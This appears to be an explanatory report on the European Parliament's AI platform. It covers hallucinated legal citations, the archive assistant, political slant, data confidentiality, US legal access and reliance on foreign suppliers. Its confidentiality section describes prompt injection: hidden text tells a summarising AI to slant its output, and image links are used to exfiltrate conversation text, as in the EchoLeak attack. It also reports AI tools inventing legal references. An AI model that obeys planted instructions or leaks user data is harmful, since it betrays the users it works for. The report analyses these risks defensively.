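No comparable study of the European Parliament seems to exist. Suvanto and colleagues knew of only one other attempt to detect AI-written parliamentary text, which tested a detector on speeches whose origin was already known. They say their method would work for other parliaments with open data. In the European Parliament, MEPs' written questions to the Commission would be easier to start with than amendments, because they are continuous prose and the Parliament publishes them under the MEP's name. Questions from before late 2022 could be used to measure the false-positive rate for each language.

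## What errors and slants can AI bring into legislative work, and would the platform prevent them?

The invented laws that committee chairs complained about in July are among the easier AI errors to catch, because anyone can look up whether a law exists. Bad advice about a real law takes longer to refute. At the November event, Secretary-General Alessandro Chiocchetti described an MEP who had received wrong legal advice from an AI tool. Stanciuc reports that the Parliament's lawyers needed two days to prove the advice wrong, and according to Le Monde Informatique, the tool was ChatGPT.

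Both outlets relay Politico, and neither gives the legal question or says whether the MEP acted on the advice. Two days is still believable. Suppose a chatbot answers within seconds that EU law forbids a national tax break. A lawyer then has to work out which provision the answer could rest on, look for exceptions and later changes, and read the judgments that interpret it. If no such rule exists, the lawyer has to search everywhere it might have been.

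### Why do models invent legal references?

A model completes a reference to EU law by continuing a familiar pattern, without looking anything up. The general form of such references appears very often in its training texts, but the number of a particular regulation, say on honey labelling, may appear too rarely for the model to learn it. The model can then produce a correctly formatted reference with the wrong number.

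Training can also reward guesses. Suppose a developer gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. If a wrong answer instead loses the model 1 point, guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" only when the guess has more than a 50% chance of being right.

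Models seem to make more errors where they have less material to draw on. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), older models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, wrote exam answers, and a law graduate checked the laws and court decisions they cited. Of the references, 14.8% of those to laws and 66.9% of those to court decisions were false, meaning that the source did not exist or contradicted the quotation. The models cited the fewest sources on criminal procedure and got 41.4% of those wrong, the highest rate of any subject.

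The user's question can contribute to the error. Someone who asks which article lets the Commission postpone a deadline has assumed that such an article exists. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), which is about people who go to court without a lawyer, argues that the most worrying and probably most common outcome is that a model builds on the user's mistaken premise. It presents this as a plausible expectation and does not measure it. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) provides a way to test for this problem by including trap questions about nonexistent provisions of the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and its Saudi counterpart.

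### How often do current models do it?

The best current models rarely invent a law. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on questions about Thai law, first from memory and then with a search tool available. It counted a citation as invented if the law or the cited section did not exist.

| Condition | Models | Invented citations |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.2% each |
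| With a search tool | 13 closed models and 2 open-weight DeepSeek models | at or near zero |
| With a search tool | Qwen3-8B | 19.2% |
| With a search tool | OpenThai 2.0 Legal | 19.4% |
| With a search tool | ThaiLLM 8B models | 2.0–23.8% |

The models in the last three rows had the same tool as the others but rarely or never used it. A platform therefore gains little from offering a search function if its use is left to the model. It would be safer for the platform to run the search itself every time, especially with small models.

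If MEPs' offices used such a model to draft 3,000 amendments, each with one reference from the model's memory, even a 0.2% rate would mean that about six cited a law or section that does not exist. This assumes that the Thai rate carries over to EU law, which nobody has shown.

Newer models have not always been better. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 legal drafting prompts. GPT-5.1 invented citations significantly more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, so this doesn't contradict the Thai results for later models. The type of source may also matter, since the Japanese exam answers were much less reliable on court decisions than on laws. Amendments mostly refer to legislation, but legal advice of the kind the MEP asked for often depends on court decisions, where a model is probably more likely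 to make mistakes.

### What happened with the archive assistant?

The Parliament already uses retrieval, in which a system fetches real documents before a model answers. Its archives unit runs an assistant called Ask the EP Archives, or Archibot, which answers questions about the institution's historical documents. Euronews (2024) reported in October that Archibot used Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for building AI applications. Anthropic's customer story *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude* puts the collection at 2.1 million documents and claims an 80% reduction in the time needed to search and analyse them, but does not explain how that reduction was measured.

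Ludovic Delépine, who works for the Parliament, explains the design in *Future-proofing archives in the digital age* (2025). Software cuts each document into overlapping chunks of about 300 tokens and converts each chunk into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the system runs a keyword search, keeping the 10 best results, and a search by meaning, keeping the 20 closest. The search by meaning allows a question in Maltese to find a document in French. Another program ranks the 30 results again, drops those that score too far below the best one, and passes at most eight to the language model, which writes its answer from them.

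Delépine's claim that this grounds the answers in archival sources and avoids the hallucination problem is too strong. The search can miss the right document, or find a passage that contains a rule but not the exception two pages later. The model can also misstate what it receives. According to Delépine, the system runs at temperature 0, which makes the model pick the most probable token each time. This reduces random variation between answers, but users may keep getting the same wrong answer.

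Tests of other systems suggest that retrieval reduces errors but does not eliminate them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites earlier results in which commercial legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, while general-purpose models did so on at least 58%. Those tools are now old. In the Japanese study, supplying the text of the law lowered the error rate for every model, but 22.8% of o3's references were still false.

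The best-known criticism of the archive assistant came from the ICCL in April 2025. The ICCL had requested the Parliament's test documents, which contained 30 questions in French, and it highlighted one answer that named the first president as "Robert Schuman 7". Its article is unclear about whether the question concerned the Commission's or the Parliament's first president. If it was about the Commission, the answer was wrong, because the Commission's first president was Walter Hallstein.

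If the question was about the Parliament, the answer was closer to correct. Schuman became president of the European Parliamentary Assembly in 1958, although Paul-Henri Spaak had been the first to lead its predecessor, in 1952. ICCL suggests that the 7 came from the address of a Brussels café that Claude had memorised, but it could also be a footnote or source number that the system copied into its answer.

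ICCL does not say how many of the 30 answers were wrong. Thirty questions are too few to show that a system is reliable. Even if all 30 answers had been correct, the true error rate could still have been almost 10%, because a system with a 9.5% error rate has about a 5% chance of answering all 30 correctly (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05).

ICCL's other objections are stronger. The Parliament compared only two language models, Claude and Amazon's Titan, and did not assess alternatives that work without a language model. Its documents describe the expected users as researchers, archivists and historians, who are likely to check sources, but it opened the assistant to everyone. ICCL argued that the public would treat information on the Parliament's website as authoritative.

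The Parliament does not appear to have published a reply to the criticism. Delépine presented the system at a conference two months later, and the resulting article does not mention the criticism. In August 2026 the website of the Archives of the European Parliament still offered the assistant, without naming its model. The unit's dashboard covers archival documents from 1952 to 1984 and more than 580,000 parliamentary questions, so it would be little help in checking an amendment to a current law.

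### Can software check the references?

A program can fairly easily check that a cited law exists by finding each reference in a draft, converting it to a standard form and looking it up in a register. This works well for EU law because each act has a unique code, such as 32016R0679 for the GDPR. The program could also flag a reference to Article 101 of the GDPR, which has only 99 articles.

It would not flag a claim that Article 17 gives people the right to move their data to another service. Article 17 exists, but it covers the right to have data erased, and the right to move data is in Article 20. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) warns that such errors, including overstating what a statute permits, can change a legal analysis while the text still sounds plausible. To catch them, a program has to compare the claim with the text of the article. That usually takes another language model,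 which can also be wrong.

The register can also cause errors, because gaps in it can make real laws look invented. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same AI-written texts against two copies of one national law registry, made ten weeks apart. 15–21% of the citations counted as invented with one copy, and 0.1–1.1% with the other. The order of the four systems tested also changed.

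A checker for the Parliament would face this problem constantly, because MEPs often amend one draft law with another in mind that is still under negotiation. It would need to cover the Commission's proposals as well as adopted laws, and identify which version of a law was in force on a given date. If it raised too many false alarms, MEPs' assistants would soon start ignoring them.

### Political slant

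An assistant can look up a suspicious reference, but a slanted text may contain no false statement to check. A model asked to summarise the debate on nuclear power might give accurate arguments for both sides but choose stronger ones for one of them. It might also sort 800 amendments into themes and place a small group's main demand under "other".

Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas (2025), in *ParliaBench*, cite earlier research that found language models to be biased towards the views of Western, educated populations, but their own study was about whether a model can sound like a politician of a given party. They took five small models, including an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral, and trained them further on speeches from the British parliament. They then compared 27,560 speeches generated by the original and retrained models.

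One of their measures places political orientations on a scale from −6 (far left) through 0 (centre) to +6 (far right). It finds the orientation whose real speeches most resemble the generated one, then lowers the score if that is not the orientation requested:

score = similarity to the closest orientation × (1 − distance from the requested orientation ÷ 12)

Suppose the request was for a centrist speech, but the result most resembles far-right speeches, with a similarity of 0.6. The distance between the two positions is 6, so the score is 0.6 × (1 − 6/12) = 0.3. If the result had most resembled centrist speeches, with the same similarity, it would have scored 0.6.

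All five models scored higher on this measure after the extra training. The retrained models generally did better at centre-left and centre-right speeches than at those from the extremes, probably because 88% of the dataset came from those two positions. A parliament that trained a model on its own debates could therefore serve its mainstream groups better than the rest. However, one model imitated the bishops in the House of Lords well, although they are a small group, because their speeches are fairly consistent.

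ParliaBench is a weak test of slant because every request specified a political position, and slant matters most when the user hasn't asked for one. The benchmark also doesn't check facts, so a speech that cites an invented law can score as well as an accurate one. Some of its scores came from a language model acting as a judge, and no people checked the results.

In *Llama meets EU* (2024), Ilias Chalkidis and Stephanie Brandl further trained a Llama model on European Parliament speeches from individual party families, then gave it a questionnaire designed for voters in European elections. Its answers moved substantially towards the positions of the party family whose speeches it had been trained on. A developer or institution can therefore change a model's political leaning, deliberately or by accident.

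The Parliament could test the Hub's models for slant by asking each one to assess the same amendment twice, attributed first to a left-wing group and then to a right-wing group. A consistent difference between the two assessments across a few hundred amendments would be hard to explain by chance. This test would detect favouritism towards a group, but not a preference for certain policies regardless of who proposes them.

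### Does AI writing help change the writer's mind?

An AI writing assistant can shift its users' opinions, at least when it is deliberately one-sided. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to argue that it is, others had one set up to argue that it isn't, and a control group wrote without help. The assistant's position affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

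An MEP who has campaigned on a subject for ten years is unlikely to change sides because of a suggested sentence. A slight push could matter more on the technical matters that make up much of an MEP's work, where the MEP may have no settled view and an assistant often writes the first draft. The experiment used a now very old model that the researchers had deliberately biased, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how large it would be with the Hub's models. If many offices used the same model, though, even a small effect would push them all in the same direction.

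### Would the Hub prevent these errors?

Using a model through the Hub does not by itself make it more accurate. If ChatGPT is one of the Hub's external models, as the July coverage reported, the MEP in Chiocchetti's example could have received the same wrong advice there. Lawyers have the same problem with professional tools. *Commit or Abstain?* describes an October 2026 case in which a US federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal claims from an AI tool from Westlaw, an established legal research service, without checking them.

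The Hub might increase the number of invented references in confidential drafts, because it is meant to move sensitive work from public chatbots to local models, which are generally weaker. In the Thai tests, the high rates came from small open-weight models that rarely searched. The Hub uses different models, some of them probably much larger, so the Parliament would have to run its own test to find out how often they invent references.

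The Hub's designers could reduce the risk by adding a search of EU law. The law is public, so the Parliament could keep a full copy on its own servers, where a local model could use it without any part of a confidential draft leaving the building. Neither The Next Web's description of the Hub nor the November articles mention such a search or automatic citation checks. The published descriptions are short and mostly about the choice of models, so the beta could still have these features.

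A citation check might work better in AT4AM, the program MEPs' offices use to write amendments, than in the Hub. It would cover every draft, including those written with a personal ChatGPT account or copied from a lobbyist. It would also catch ordinary typing mistakes, and no one would have to prove that AI was involved.

Before choosing models, the Parliament could test them with a few hundred questions about EU law, including trap questions. If a model answered 300 without an error, its true error rate on similar questions would probably be below 1%. The Parliament would need to run the test in several languages and repeat it whenever a supplier changed a model.

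Training could help users recognise what the tests miss. Pierluigi Casale, who worked on AI at the Parliament but was on leave at the time, told Verdict, apparently in 2024, that people always have to validate what such software does, first in a small group and then in larger ones. He also described an earlier in-house tool for summarising documents, which a head of unit had liked because staff who received a document in the evening would otherwise not have read it by morning. That is useful, but someone who has read only the summary can't notice what it left out. The Next Web reported that one of the Hub's workshops promised to help staff "work smarter and faster", but didn't say whether the workshops also covered checking the AI's output.

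The guidelines Chiocchetti announced would require people to check AI-assisted work before it goes out. An official platform could lead staff to check less, because they may trust an answer more when it appears under the Parliament's logo, as ICCL feared the public would with the archive assistant. A clear warning beside each legal answer, with a link to the article it relies on, would at least make checking quick.

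The Parliament could also learn from its mistakes more easily on a shared platform than on hundreds of private accounts. If the lawyers who spent two days on one wrong answer could record their correction in the Hub, the next MEP to ask a similar question might see it first. That would mean storing some users' questions, which is awkward when they concern confidential drafts.

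## Does the platform keep confidential documents confidential?

How well the Hub protects a document depends mainly on which model the user picks. With an external model, the supplier's contract and home country matter a great deal. Both local and external models should be safer than a public chatbot, provided the Parliament has negotiated decent terms with the suppliers.

An MEP's office handles a lot of text that could do harm if it leaked. A rapporteur's notes for talks with the Council may list the concessions to offer last, which national governments would like to know. Lobbyists could use an unpublished compromise to work out which political group to press. A citizen's petition may describe an illness or a dispute with an employer. According to The Next Web, the Parliament has barred its staff from putting sensitive information into public AI tools since April 2024, and Stanciuc reports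 that the coming guidelines will include a similar rule. The Hub would give people who follow such rules an alternative.

Coverage of the Hub describes no leak of a parliamentary document through a chatbot, but this is only mildly reassuring because the Parliament would probably never notice one.

### What did the Parliament switch off in February 2026?

On 16 February 2026 the Parliament told MEPs it had disabled the AI features built into their work devices, according to Cyber Daily's *EU Parliament prohibits AI features on lawmaker devices to mitigate cyber risk* (2026). The disabled features listed in The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) are writing assistants, text summaries, virtual assistants and web page summaries.

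The Parliament's technical support desk explained the decision in an email, quoted by Politico and then in Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears*. Some of the features sent data to cloud services for "tasks that could be handled locally". The IT department did not yet know how much data the suppliers received, and would keep the features off until it did. Someone who taps "summarise" on a long email may not realise that the phone is sending the email to a cloud service.

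Email, calendars and document programs kept working, according to Spotmedia's *European Parliament blocks AI functions on official devices used by MEPs*. The Parliament gave only advice for private phones and tablets, asking MEPs to review their AI settings, keep work emails and documents away from AI tools that scan content, and be careful with apps that request broad access to their data.

Outlets disagree about which devices had AI features disabled. Computing includes laptops, The Next Web mentions tablets and smartphones, and CADE's *European Parliament disables AI features on lawmakers’ tablets over data security concerns* mentions only tablets. The Parliament declined to name the manufacturers or operating systems, so the exact list is not public.

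The measure appears to have covered only built-in AI tools, although some headlines made it sound like a ban on all AI tools. Ground News' *European Parliament Bars Lawmakers From AI Tools* (2026) summarised it as cutting access to generative AI. Whittaker's *European Parliament blocks AI on lawmakers’ devices, citing security risks* (2026) has a headline nearly as broad, but its first sentence limits the measure to "baked-in" tools. According to Spotmedia, an unnamed European official also told reporters that the measure concerned only integrated functions. Nothing in these reports suggests that the Parliament stopped people from opening ChatGPT in a browser, and five months later some 2,100 people there were using AI every day.

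The Hub's external models also send text off the device, but the user chooses to send it, and the Parliament can know which company receives it and on what terms. In February the IT department objected that it lacked this information about the built-in features. To be consistent, it would need the same information about ChatGPT and Claude before approving them.

### Which laws apply?

The GDPR does not apply to the EU's own institutions. A parallel law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1725* (2018), covers their handling of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. It protects the citizen with the petition, but gives much less protection to a secret compromise on fishing quotas, which may contain no personal data except a staff member's name.

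Under this law, the Parliament is the "controller" of the personal data in the Hub if it decides why and how the platform uses it. A supplier that handles the data on the Parliament's behalf is a "processor" and needs a contract that sets out its duties. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent authority, checks whether the institutions comply and can order them to change or stop what they are doing.

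The European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) current guidance, *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (version 2, October 2025), confirms that institutions may use generative AI in principle, but that the regulation applies in full whenever personal data are involved. An institution needs a legal basis for processing the data, and it cannot use "legitimate interest", which companies often rely on to train models. The EDPS expects most institutions to rely instead on a public task laid down in EU law. The institution also remains responsible when a supplier transfers personal data outside Europe on its behalf.

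The institution must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. This is a written analysis of what could go wrong for the people concerned and how to reduce the risk. If reasonable measures can't reduce the risk enough, the institution must consult the EDPS.

When ICCL examined the archive assistant in 2025, it found that the Parliament had done no such assessment. The Parliament also had no direct contract for Claude or for Amazon's service, because it bought access through the European Commission's cloud contract. Buying through an intermediary can be lawful, but it means the terms that protect the text are in the Commission's contract. Skipping the assessment was tolerable for a tool that answers questions about historical archives, but it would be much harder to defend for the Hub, which will handle live drafts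 and letters from citizens.

Regulation 2023/2841 sets the security rules for the institutions' computer systems, whether or not they hold personal data, so it also covers the fishing compromise. Each institution must assess its cybersecurity risks, adopt measures against them under its top management's oversight, and keep a security plan up to date. The measures must address cloud services and suppliers as well as the institution's own machines. After a significant incident, the institution must send an early warning within 24 hours to CERT-EU, the institutions' shared cybersecurity service, and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

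Neither regulation specifies which models the Parliament must host itself. In its guidance, the EDPS describes a fictional institution that, after a security assessment, runs a speech recognition system on its own premises instead of using the developer's online service, and hires an outside auditor to check the installation. The Hub's local models follow the same approach, though no one has reported an outside audit.

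### What did the Microsoft 365 case settle?

The best guide to what the Parliament's contracts should contain is a dispute over the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365, which includes Word, Outlook and Teams. The EDPS investigated whether this use was lawful, starting in May 2021 according to *European Commission’s use of M365 infringes data protection rules for EU institutions* (2024). The year before the investigation began, the EU's Court of Justice had struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, in the Schrems II judgment.

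In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke data protection rules. ITPro's *European Commission falls foul of data protection regulations over Microsoft 365 use* reported that the EDPS gave the Commission until 9 December 2024 to suspend the resulting data flows to Microsoft and its partners outside the EU, and to bring its use of the software into line with the law.

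The Commission filed a compliance report three days before the deadline, and months of talks followed. The supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, closed the case on 11 July 2025, more than four years after it began. The letter, Wiewiórowski (2025), in *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission’s use of Microsoft 365*, explains which changes satisfied him:

- **Purpose.** The Commission specified which types of personal data Microsoft handles and why, and gave it binding instructions to use them only to provide the service. It also took steps to keep this true if Microsoft changes how the software works.
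- **Transfers.** The amended contract names the recipients and the countries to which data may go. Microsoft moved more of its operations into the EU, although some exceptional transfers continue.
- **Disclosure.** For data processed in Europe, Microsoft may hand them to an authority only if EU or national law requires it. Only such law may stop Microsoft from telling the Commission about a request.

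All three apply to the Hub. A contract for ChatGPT would have to specify whether OpenAI may use the Parliament's text for anything besides producing an answer, where its machines and support staff are, and what it does when a foreign court asks for the text. The condition about later changes matters even more for AI than for office software, because AI suppliers often replace models and add features.

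The decision covers only the Commission's use of Microsoft 365, so it doesn't clear the AI models that the Parliament uses through Microsoft's cloud. But the contract that the Commission amended is between Microsoft and several EU institutions, so the Parliament may be able to use some of the improved terms.

### How do the local and external routes compare?

Public chatbots are in the table because they are what the Hub is meant to replace.

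| | Local model | External model through the Hub | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the text? | The Parliament's administrators and any contractors with access | The same people, and the outside company within the limits of the contract | The company, under its ordinary terms |
| How long do copies last? | The Parliament decides | The Parliament decides for its copy, and the contract for the company's | The company's terms and the user's settings decide |
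| May the text train a model? | Only if the Parliament wants it to | Only if the contract allows it | Often, unless the user opts out |
| Who can demand it? | European authorities, within limits | Also authorities in the company's home country | Also authorities in the company's home country |

Even when a model runs on local servers, the people who maintain them can often access the data they hold. According to the European Ombudsman, only authorised staff with a need to know can see users' data on GPT@EC, the Commission's platform, and the system records every use of the encryption keys. In the Parliament, rival political groups would share one platform, so many users may worry more about a leak within the institution than about one at a technology company in California.

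When a model is external, employees of the company that runs it may also read some requests, typically after an automatic filter flags possible abuse. Companies often keep requests for a few weeks for this purpose. OpenAI's standard terms for its developer interface have allowed it to keep them for up to 30 days, though some customers can get OpenAI to agree to keep nothing.

A zero-retention agreement protects text better than a promise to delete it later, because a court can order a company to keep text it has stored. In May 2025 a US judge in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary accounts and most use of the developer interface until that September, but not customers with a zero-retention agreement.

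Training is probably the easiest of the four points to settle by contract, because suppliers commonly promise business customers not to train on their text. Computing reports that officials worried about this in February, since a model trained on a confidential document could later reproduce parts of it for a stranger. This is possible but fairly unlikely for a draft that appears only once in the training text, and a copy in the company's logs is the more immediate danger.

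The EU treaties make the Union's archives inviolable, so national authorities such as the Belgian police can't seize data from the Parliament's own servers without the Parliament's consent or permission from the Court of Justice. This protection binds EU countries but not an American judge dealing with an American company.

### Can American authorities demand the text?

US authorities can obtain data held by an American company, even when the data are on a server abroad. The CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, requires providers of communication and computing services to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" in response to a valid order. Congress passed it while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. Its wording is probably broad enough to cover hosted AI services.

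Whether US authorities can obtain the Parliament's data depends on who controls it. They can reach text that Claude processes in an Amazon data centre in Frankfurt, because Amazon is subject to US law. They cannot get text that Llama or GPT-OSS processes in the Parliament from Meta or OpenAI, because neither company has access to what users type into copies of its models on other people's machines. On this point, an American model run locally is safer for the Parliament than a European model on an American company's cloud.

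Under the law, American investigators normally need a warrant from a judge, based on evidence of a crime, to obtain the content of someone's messages from European servers. A company can challenge an order, but the law's special procedure for conflicts with foreign law is available only if the foreign government has an agreement with the United States. The EU and the United States began negotiating one in 2019. Intelligence agencies work under separate surveillance laws, with different limits.

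US authorities can get some information from technology companies without a judge's approval. In early 2026, according to Computing, the Department of Homeland Security sent technology companies hundreds of subpoenas about people who had criticised the Trump administration. Meta, Google and Reddit reportedly complied in several cases. If a parliamentary assistant uses a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI can link the conversations to that person. Requests sent through the Hub may carry only the Parliament's API key, so the company receiving them would have less to hand over.

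A European contract can't remove the conflict between US and European law. If a US court orders a supplier to hand over a draft stored on a server in Dublin, and the contract allows disclosure only under European law, the supplier has to break either the contract or the order. Microsoft France's legal director told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's approval, although he said this had not happened. The contract still helps, because it obliges the supplier to object and usually to warn the customer. But the supplier can't hand over text it has already deleted, so a short retention period may protect the Parliament better than storing the data in Europe.

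### Are transfers of personal data to the United States still legal?

As of November 2026, personal data can legally be transferred from the EU to the United States, mainly under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Under this framework, American companies commit publicly to protect European data and the US government accepts some limits on surveillance. The European Commission approved it on 10 July 2023, after the Court of Justice had struck down two earlier arrangements. The EU's General Court upheld that approval in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who brought the case, has appealed.

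A newer problem is the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 that a president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the companies' promises under the framework, and the European Commission's approval of the framework refers to the FTC's independence. One month later Anu Talus, who chairs the board of European data protection authorities, wrote to the European Commission about the ruling (Talus, 2026, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*). The board wanted the European Commission to review the framework.

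US and EU officials played down the danger at a conference in November. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that Alex Greenstein, a US official, said the FTC could still enforce companies' commitments. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly affects the commercial side of the framework, not the rules on government access.

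The argument depends on that distinction, and critics have reason to doubt it. noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), a letter from an Austrian privacy group, argues that the ruling makes all independent authorities within the US executive unconstitutional. If so, it also threatens the body that hears Europeans' complaints about American surveillance, whose independence is already an issue in Latombe's case. Even on the narrower reading, Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) argues that the transfer regime is in danger because it assumes that the FTC is independent. The officials have an obvious interest in defending their own agreement, and the court has twice disagreed with such assurances. But it has not ruled on this framework, and Max Schrems, whose complaints brought down the two earlier frameworks, had not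 filed a new complaint by mid-November.

If the court struck the framework down, the Parliament could use other legal tools, such as standard contract clauses, but it would have to assess for itself whether American law protects the data well enough. Local models would be unaffected. External models on servers in Europe would be affected only where support staff or backups outside Europe receive personal data. The framework doesn't protect confidential text that contains no personal data, or prevent orders under the CLOUD Act.

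### What can go wrong with a local model?

The simplest way for a confidential text to leave the Parliament is for a user to choose the wrong model. A parliamentary assistant who used ChatGPT for a press release may leave it selected and later paste in a negotiating note. If the Parliament's users sent 2,000 sensitive requests a day and chose an external model by mistake for one in 200, ten would leave the Parliament every day. The platform could reduce this by starting every new conversation with a local model, or by asking for confirmation when a file carries a confidentiality marking. Neither measure would catch an unmarked text that someone copies from an email.

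Logs are a second weak point because they gather many offices' secrets in one place. If the Parliament kept conversations for 90 days, as the Commission does on GPT@EC, and 2,100 people each sent ten requests per working day, the logs would hold about 1.3 million requests. An intruder who could read them would learn far more than from one parliamentary assistant's ChatGPT account. Even logs without the text of the conversations can be revealing. The EDPS (2026) notice about its own use of GPT@EC lists IP addresses and device details among the data that security monitoring may process. An insider could also infer something from a burst of requests from one office on the night before a vote.

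In 2024 the Parliament told staff that someone had gained access to documents in its recruitment system, PEOPLE, including copies of identity cards and criminal records. The breach affected more than 8,000 current and former employees. Deleting conversations quickly would limit the damage from a similar breach of the Hub, but it would leave investigators with less evidence of how the breach happened.

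Someone can also plant instructions to the model in a document, a technique called prompt injection. A language model receives the user's request and the attached file as one text, and it can't reliably distinguish the instructions from the rest. For example, a lobbyist could send a position paper with a line of white text on a white background, instructing any AI that summarises it to describe one clause as uncontroversial. The person summarising it would see a normal document and get a slanted summary. Prompt injection works on both local and external models.

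To steal text, an attacker must also get the model to send it out. The hidden line might tell the model to add a picture to its answer whose web address contains words from the conversation. When the user's browser tries to load the picture, it sends those words to the attacker's server. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot that needed only an incoming email. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

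A local model without web access is much harder to exploit in this way, provided the Hub also blocks outside pictures and links in its answers. The danger grows if the Parliament later connects the model to email or shared folders, because the model could then reach files the user never attached. The EDPS advises institutions to prepare for prompt injection, to let testers attack their systems, and to check that a model that searches a document collection doesn't reveal personal data from it. The Parliament's tests should also check that one political group's questions can't bring up another group's files.

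### Which of the Hub's safeguards are unpublished?

Nearly all the facts needed to judge whether the platform keeps documents confidential are unknown. These include the suppliers' terms, the location of the external models, how long the Hub keeps conversations, and who can open them.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description of the defences would help an attacker, but that reason does not apply to retention periods or the names of suppliers. Regulation 2018/1725 requires EU institutions to keep a public register of how they process personal data. The Ombudsman's office has published its record for GPT@EC, but neither a record nor an impact assessment for the Hub seems to be public.

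Anyone in the EU can request these documents under the Parliament's public access rules. ICCL obtained the archive assistant's test questions this way, but the Parliament blacked out security details.

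## Why are most of the models American, and could the Parliament use only European ones?

Four of the five models in the Hub's beta are American, and only Mistral Small is European. The Parliament could already run a platform with only European models, but its users would lose ChatGPT and Claude, the most capable options on the list. They would probably notice the difference most in smaller languages such as Maltese.

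The Parliament has not explained how it chose the models. Familiarity probably played a part, since people will give up their personal ChatGPT accounts more readily if the Hub offers ChatGPT. There are also few European companies to choose from, because training a leading model takes a huge amount of money. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, and OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round the same year. Ability can't have been the only criterion. Chinese open-weight models beat Mistral's in both of the multilingual tests described earlier, yet the Hub offers none, not even as a local model.

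The EU is pursuing digital sovereignty, the ability of European institutions to run their technology without depending on foreign suppliers. Monitor therefore called the mostly American list of models somewhat ironic, and The Next Web called it an awkward contradiction. Where a model runs affects digital sovereignty more than its developer's nationality does.

### What if an American supplier cut the Parliament off?

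If OpenAI closed the Parliament's account, the Hub would lose ChatGPT, but GPT-OSS, which OpenAI also makes, would still work. Its parameters are stored on the Parliament's own machines, so OpenAI can't turn it off. OpenAI also published GPT-OSS under a standard open-source licence, which it can't withdraw from users who follow the terms.

A sudden cut-off is unlikely but plausible. In 2025, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him, though Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. Ordinary business decisions disrupt access more often. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users after complaints. An institution that had spent months testing the old model would have had to start testing again with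 the new one.

Having one model on its own servers does not give the Parliament the right to use the next one. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its licence did not allow individuals living in the EU or companies based there to use the models. The Parliament is neither an individual nor a company, so it is unclear whether the exclusion applies to it, but a new licence like this can leave European users with an older model.

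A European developer can make similar decisions. Mistral released Mistral Medium 3 in 2025 without publishing its parameters. The company also has American investors, although its largest shareholder since 2025 has been ASML, a Dutch maker of chip equipment.

The Parliament would depend on imported chips whichever models it used. American companies design most of the chips that run large models in Europe, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to 17 of the 27 EU countries, including Luxembourg, where the Parliament has some of its offices. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. The harm from such a cap would be gradual, because chips already installed keep working for years.

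| | If the supplier cuts off the Parliament | Who decides on newer versions? | Needs imported chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Claude | Stops at once | OpenAI or Anthropic | Yes |
| Llama or GPT-OSS, run locally | Keeps working | Meta or OpenAI | Yes |
| Mistral Small, run locally | Keeps working | Mistral | Yes |
| An open-weight Mistral model on a European cloud | Stops until the Parliament moves it to another host | Mistral | Yes |

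Replacing Llama with Mistral Small would therefore change little, except that the Parliament would get new versions from a company in Paris instead of one in California. Replacing ChatGPT or Claude with a European service would make more difference, partly because American authorities can demand data from American companies.

### The three-month wait for Mythos 5

A supplier can also decide who gets a new model first. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September 2026, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

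The delay matters because Mythos 5 has powerful cyber capabilities. An agency that gets such a model early can look for security flaws in European systems before attackers find them. There are good reasons to limit access, since the model could also help attackers, but an American company decided how long a European public agency would wait.

ENISA's situation is only loosely comparable to the Hub's, because Anthropic sells Claude Sonnet to anyone and drafting an amendment doesn't require a model like Mythos 5. A rule to buy only European models also wouldn't have helped ENISA unless a European company offered a comparable model.

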